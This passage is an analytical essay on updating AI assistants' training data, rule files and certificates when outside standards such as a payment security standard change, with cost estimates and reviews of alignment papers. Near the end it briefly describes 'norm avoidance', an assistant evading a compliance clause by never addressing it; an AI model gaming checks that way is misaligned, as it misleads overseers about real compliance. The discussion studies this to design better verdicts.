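Changing the rule text leaves the clearest record, since an assessor can read the old and new clauses side by side. Nobody can read a change in billions of weights, so the evidence for a retrained model is its data and test results. Reproducible snapshots are most valuable in this case. Discounting old labels by age is the hardest change to explain, because the developer can't point to a clause that reduced a particular label's influence.

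Under the AI Act, however, the legal question depends on whether the provider planned the change and what the change does, not on the size of the update. A one-line edit to a rule file could change a system's purpose from summarising job applications to rejecting them. Retraining on new labels could be less serious if the provider had planned it and the system still met every requirement. A developer should therefore describe expected rule changes in the first application, along with the tests and pass marks that each update must meet.

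### Certificates that expect change

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a certificate should list a system's permitted uses and the contexts in which each is permitted, and that assessors should revise the list as they learn more. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the testing as moving through early, transitional and confirmatory stages, though not always in that order. The process ends with a set of acceptable uses and restarts when the environment changes.

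Under such a scheme, a payment assistant might have permission to answer questions about office logins and wireless networks, but not about tills. When the new password minimum took effect, the assessor could suspend the permission for office logins until the assistant passed the revised test. The permission for wireless networks would stay in force because its clauses hadn't changed. A rule register suits this scheme because it shows which permissions depend on which clauses.

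The proposal came from work on autonomous machines such as cars, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy. Bakirtzis and colleagues call the FDA's procedures an "existence proof" that the proposal can work, but accept that regulators can't simply copy them for software. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), a later paper, calls static certification inadequate for AI systems that keep changing. It recommends giving a system more freedom step by step as evidence accumulates, and recording the decisions made in the process.

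An assessor needs a fixed version of a system to assess, because test results describe only one version. If the developer changes the system every week, the certificate soon applies to a version nobody uses, and after an accident it may be unclear which version the assessor approved. Customers would also find it hard to compare two suppliers whose permissions change at different times.

The developer can meet much of this objection by freezing each version. It can compute a hash for the main model, any small component, the rule file and the collection of texts that the system searches, and the certificate can list these hashes. Revising the certificate then means replacing one frozen version with another after agreed tests. The FDA's plans also fix the method for getting from one version to the next. Neither approach works if the developer reaches the main model through an outside service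 and the supplier changes it without notice. The developer then has to contract for a dated version that stays the same, or repeat the acceptance test whenever the supplier updates the model.

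## When old data cannot be rescued and new judgements are needed

Relabelling, reweighting and retraining work only if the old prompts and responses contain enough information to show what the new rule requires. When they don't, no method can recover the right label from them. Three gaps are common, and a developer can test for each before paying for a repair. The cost estimates below again assume two minutes for a judgement and 20 for writing and checking a response.

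### A fact that nobody recorded

Suppose an old response recommends a ten-character password for an office login. Under the current password clause, the response fails if the system supports 12 characters and passes if the system accepts at most ten. The verdict is therefore $v = g(x, y, z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $z$ is the system's limit. Nobody can recompute the verdict from $x$ and $y$ alone unless $g$ gives the same result for every $z$ consistent with the record.

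To test whether a pair can be relabelled, a team can ask someone who knows the standard to describe two businesses that could have sent the same prompt but need different verdicts. If they can, relabelling the pair is guesswork, and adding annotators won't help. If 80% of annotators assume the business has a modern system, their votes will split 80 to 20, which looks like ordinary noise. Another hundred votes would only give a more precise estimate of how many annotators make that assumption.

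The developer may find the missing fact elsewhere in the conversation. If not, an editor can write two versions of the prompt, one for a system that accepts long passwords and one for a system that limits them to ten characters. Editing 1,000 pairs takes about 33 hours at two minutes a pair. A program can then work out the verdicts on length, but a clause that needs human judgement requires four verdicts per pair, which adds another 133 hours. Real users didn't ask the edited questions, so some of the ambiguous originals should stay in the data, with responses that ask the user about the system.

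The annotator's reason can be missing too. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on bringing AI and institutions into line with people's values, objects that preferences only rank options and don't show why anyone holds them. An annotator may have chosen an answer recommending a 12-character password for the protection it gives or for the answer's friendly tone, and the ranking alone can't distinguish the two. Asking again takes one judgement, but it produces a new label and doesn't recover the old reason.

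### Situations the data never contained

Version 4.0 of the payment standard added a requirement to protect staff against phishing. A dataset from 2021 might contain many questions about anti-virus software but none about phishing emails, so there would be nothing to relabel for the new requirement.

A reward model trained on neighbouring topics may not judge answers accurately under a new clause. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that annotators judge answers against criteria suited to a particular context, so a reward model trained on their judgements is unlikely to be a good guide outside it. A developer can check by writing 100 pairs on the new clause and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on familiar clauses. If the two are close, the old data was sufficient.

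When old data cannot be rescued, somebody has to write new examples. If a prompt takes five minutes to write, a compliant answer takes 20, and confirming that a second answer fails takes two, each pair takes 27 minutes and 300 pairs take 135 hours. Having a language model write both answers cuts the time to nine minutes per attempt, but an attempt is useful only if one answer passes and the other fails. A model that reads the rules may need no new training pairs, but it still needs new test cases.

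Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that full coverage of human preferences is economically infeasible, because even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements for systems with billions of users. This is a fair objection to trying to cover every taste in every context, but a single clause of the rules is much narrower, and a few hundred well-chosen pairs may cover it.

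### Better is not the same as acceptable

A preference label doesn't show whether the winner was good enough, and the Bradley-Terry formula makes this exact. Take any reward model and add an amount $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

If a model's scores for every response to one prompt drop by 10, its predicted preferences stay the same. Scores of 2 and 1 fit a label as well as scores of −8 and −9. Comparisons alone can't set a pass mark that works across prompts, however many the developer collects. To see how much this matters in practice, the developer can have people mark 200 responses as passing or failing and check whether any single score separates the two groups.

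A second problem arises when one score covers several qualities. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously*, point out that a weighted sum lets a high value on one quality hide a serious violation on another. Suppose an answer's score is its helpfulness, from 0 to 10, plus 3 if it is compliant. A non-compliant answer with a helpfulness of 9 scores 9 and beats a compliant answer with a helpfulness of 5, which scores 8.

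Bao and colleagues call this a mathematical limit, but in the example any weight above 10 would make compliance win every time. Learning that weight from old labels is harder. The labels would have to include cases where a very helpful answer lost to a barely helpful one because of the clause, and annotators who worked without the clause won't have produced any. Bao and colleagues also cite a study in which about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot generated was vulnerable to attack. This only weakly supports their argument, because early versions of Copilot learned mainly by predicting existing code rather than from preferences.

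The repair is to judge each response separately. This takes about 667 hours for 10,000 pairs with no shared responses, though only mandatory clauses need it. Bao and colleagues recommend treating compliance as a constraint in training rather than as another term in the sum. A constraint on the average violation would still allow a few serious ones.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norm-following agents, also treats compliance as an obligation that is either met or not. It describes one existing design as prone to "norm avoidance", in which an agent escapes a norm by avoiding situations where it applies. An assistant could do the same by never naming a password length. Its answers would never fail the clause, so the verdicts need a separate mark for answers that should have addressed it but didn't.

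### What the labels are evidence of

All three repairs treat a label as a finding about a rule, but much of the field treats it as evidence of what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers and reports that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when annotators compare two answers, they are usually judging how well each meets a criterion such as truthfulness, rather than stating what they would like for themselves. They call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. On this view, a model should meet the standards that suit its role, and it can learn those standards from preference data.

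Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their case partly on the fact that preferences change. People learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances, sometimes to oppressive or addictive ones. When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, an assistant needs some further standard to decide which to serve. Preferences also don't settle what a model should do when other people's interests are involved. For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

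Whether old labels need updating depends on whether they are meant to capture people's preferences or to show what a standard requires. Shop owners may well still prefer eight-character passwords after the minimum rises, because short passwords are easier to remember. Labels meant to capture that preference need no update, but labels used as evidence of the standard are out of date. A developer can measure how often preference and standard differ by asking annotators which answer in each pair they would rather receive and which one follows the current rule. If the replies often differ, one label can't serve both purposes.

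Gârbacea defends preferences as the target and blames the problems on averaging them. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will serve the 40% badly. Gârbacea's remedy is to learn each person's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone. For certification, this is closer than it sounds to the position of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who also want an assistant to learn what each user prefers, separately from learning what good assistance is. Both positions let a user choose a short or long answer, but not a seven-character password minimum.

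Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the affected parties negotiate the standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to this. It puts a non-negotiable floor ahead of preferences and accepts that this rules out a great many preferences people really have. *Full-Stack Alignment* criticises written rules as well as preferences, and names OpenAI's Model Spec and constitutional AI as examples of an approach that falls short. That criticism has force against a clause requiring "appropriate" controls, but very little against one requiring 12 characters.

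*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) raises the most radical objection, that no data can make a system built on optimisation follow norms at all. It compares such a system to a recording of a witness's testimony, which produces the same words as the witness but isn't answerable to the norms of giving evidence. An assessor doesn't have to settle whether this is right, because a certificate concerns what the system does. But the paper also predicts that the system's behaviour will stop resembling norm-following in new situations, under adversarial pressure and when objectives conflict, and an acceptance test can include all three.

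For a mandatory clause, the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is the better guide, because an assessor will apply the clause regardless of what annotators prefer. But it leaves open the difficult question of who decides what the standard is.

### A model of assistants that learn slowly

Keeping obsolete data could do more than make an assistant wrong. It might also slow the people who use it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this with a mathematical model that Google DeepMind published in July. (Franklin is also an author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so the two papers aren't independent voices.)

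The model gives each simulated person a list of numbers $V$ for their values. Their personal assistant holds an estimate of those values, $M$, and a third list, $E$, represents the values that would suit current social conditions. At every step the lists change as follows:

$$M \leftarrow M + \lambda\,(V - M)$$

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V) + \text{social pull} + \text{random change}$$

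The assistant's estimate moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the person's present values. The person's values move towards the assistant's estimate with strength $\alpha$, towards current conditions with strength $w$, and towards the average of their friends' values. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user.

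If conditions drift steadily in one direction, people end up a fixed time behind:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \text{ steps}$$

The first three rows of the table apply this formula with the paper's default of $w = 0.05$. The last row changes the model.

| Assistant | $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20 |
| Default settings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
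| Learns ten times more slowly | 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 |
| Always holds current norms ($M = E$) | 0.1 | – | 7 |

The simulations used 1,000 people, each with an assistant. After a sudden change in conditions, populations with more influential assistants took longer to recover 90% of their earlier wellbeing. Recovery times rose sharply when the assistants' influence, $\alpha$, was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme change, people with weakly influential assistants ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly. Those with strongly influential ones ($\alpha = 0.5$) stayed badly adapted but kept using their assistants heavily because person and assistant still agreed, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

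"Trap" may be too strong a word, because the paper's stability proof shows that the gap eventually closes in every case. A long delay can still do harm, however. The run lasted 150 steps, and the change came at step 30. With the default values of $\lambda$ and $w$, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap would remain at the end for the strongly influenced group, compared with about 6% for the other.

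In an extension where social conditions respond to what people already value, slow assistants delay change across the whole society. If institutions adapt at the same rate as individuals learn (0.05), norms move at half their natural speed without assistants and at a third of their natural speed with the default assistants.

Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening an assistant's influence when its user falls behind, and making the assistant learn faster. In simulation, this releases people sooner. But the mechanism requires measuring the distance between a person's values and the right ones, and they concede that a real system would have to rely on substitute signals.

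None of this involved real users, and nobody estimated the settings from their behaviour. The main result, that more influence means more delay, also follows almost directly from the assumptions that the assistant learns only from its user's past and can only pull the user back towards it. When the assistant always holds the current norms, as in the last row of the table, it speeds people up, and more influence increases the effect. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI moved people away from what they already believed, reducing belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

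The model therefore suggests that slow updating is harmful if assistants influence people and learn only from old preferences. It can't show how large the effect is or whether it occurs with any existing product. For someone maintaining rules, the lesson is to update from the rule itself rather than wait for users' preferences to catch up.

### When the revision itself is wrong

The model also treats all social change as improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish useful from harmful change, and that attachment to older values might protect people if, for example, human rights protections were eroding. A system that follows every revision would not provide that protection.

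Revisions go wrong in different ways. The payment standard's publisher withdrew its wider 2022 patching rule after two years. A supplier with a seat on a drafting committee might obtain a clause that only its own product meets. An intruder might edit the rule file. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a subtler danger, which is that building one set of norms into an AI system may give some people illegitimate authority over others, because people disagree about norms and about how to choose between them. This could happen even if every rule looked sensible.

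Reporting a rule is different from obeying it. If a clause is in force, an assistant should tell a shop owner what it requires, even if the clause is a poor one, because the shop has to comply. But if a new guideline for the assistant's own conduct required it to hide a security weakness from customers, the fact that the guideline was new wouldn't be a sufficient reason to follow it.

### Who should authorise a change

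Automatic adoption is most justified when a rule takes effect at once, such as an addition to a list of sanctioned companies, because the model gives wrong answers while the change waits for approval. It also prevents a developer from quietly delaying inconvenient rules. However, it is only as trustworthy as its source, and it passes on a forged or misread clause as quickly as a genuine one.

Human approval catches those errors, and it often takes little time. Reviewing the payment standard's 64 new requirements for half an hour each would take 32 hours, and organisations had three years' notice of most of them. An approver can also notice that a clause has two plausible readings before annotators label thousands of pairs under one of them. However, approvers may approve everything without proper review, or block a rule for reasons of their own.

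A fixed core with revisable parts limits the damage when a publisher or an approver fails. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* supplies the argument for fixing the core, which is that a minimum standard doesn't work if every revision can lower it. But whoever writes the core has the most lasting power, and any mistakes in it last too. In another extension of the DeepMind model, a fixed set of developer values draws all users towards one point, even if they never meet. Much of that effect comes from representing the core as a point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using boundaries instead and penalising only conduct outside them. A short list of prohibitions works more like a boundary and leaves people free to differ within it.

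A combination seems best, with a small core that includes the procedure for changing everything else. A named person should approve revisions. A change should be adopted automatically only if it is of a kind that person has already authorised, such as a verified publisher changing a number in an existing clause. For an outside standard, the publisher decides the text, an expert confirms what it means, and the developer is responsible for applying it correctly.

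No outside body publishes a developer's own behaviour rules, so the people they affect need another way to be heard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that such standards should be justifiable to everyone concerned, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Where the parties cannot actually agree, they suggest asking what the parties would agree to. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own under different rules. Hypothetical agreement is easy to abuse, because the developer decides what the other parties would accept. If the developer published a reason for each change and allowed time for objections, the people affected could at least correct its assumptions about them.

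### When to stop patching

Cost gives the clearest sign. If checking an old pair takes $c$ minutes and a share $s$ of the checked pairs turns out to be usable, each rescued pair costs $c/s$ minutes. If a new pair costs $n$ minutes, rescue stops being worthwhile when

$$s < \frac{c}{n}$$

Checking an old pair takes two verdicts, or four minutes in total, and producing a new pair takes 27 minutes, so rescuing old pairs saves time only if more than about 15% of them are usable. A trial on 100 pairs is enough for a first estimate. If only eight are usable, each rescued pair takes 50 minutes, nearly twice as long as a new one.

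The other signs in the table come from the gaps described above. Nobody has tested them as a set, and a team should adjust them to its own costs.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A search and a random sample find no prompts on a new clause | Write prompts and responses for that clause |
| Most verdicts on a clause are "cannot tell" | Collect questions that include the missing fact, and keep some that don't |
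| Both responses fail in most pairs on a clause | Write compliant answers |
| The system passes on old prompts but fails on last month's questions about the same clause | Collect recent questions |
| Two rounds of corrected labels leave the score on changed clauses where it was | Read the failures and collect the kinds of case that the data lacks |
| Experts who have all the facts still disagree | Ask the publisher for an interpretation before collecting anything |

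New data for one clause doesn't make the rest of the dataset obsolete. The team can retire the affected labels and keep the others.
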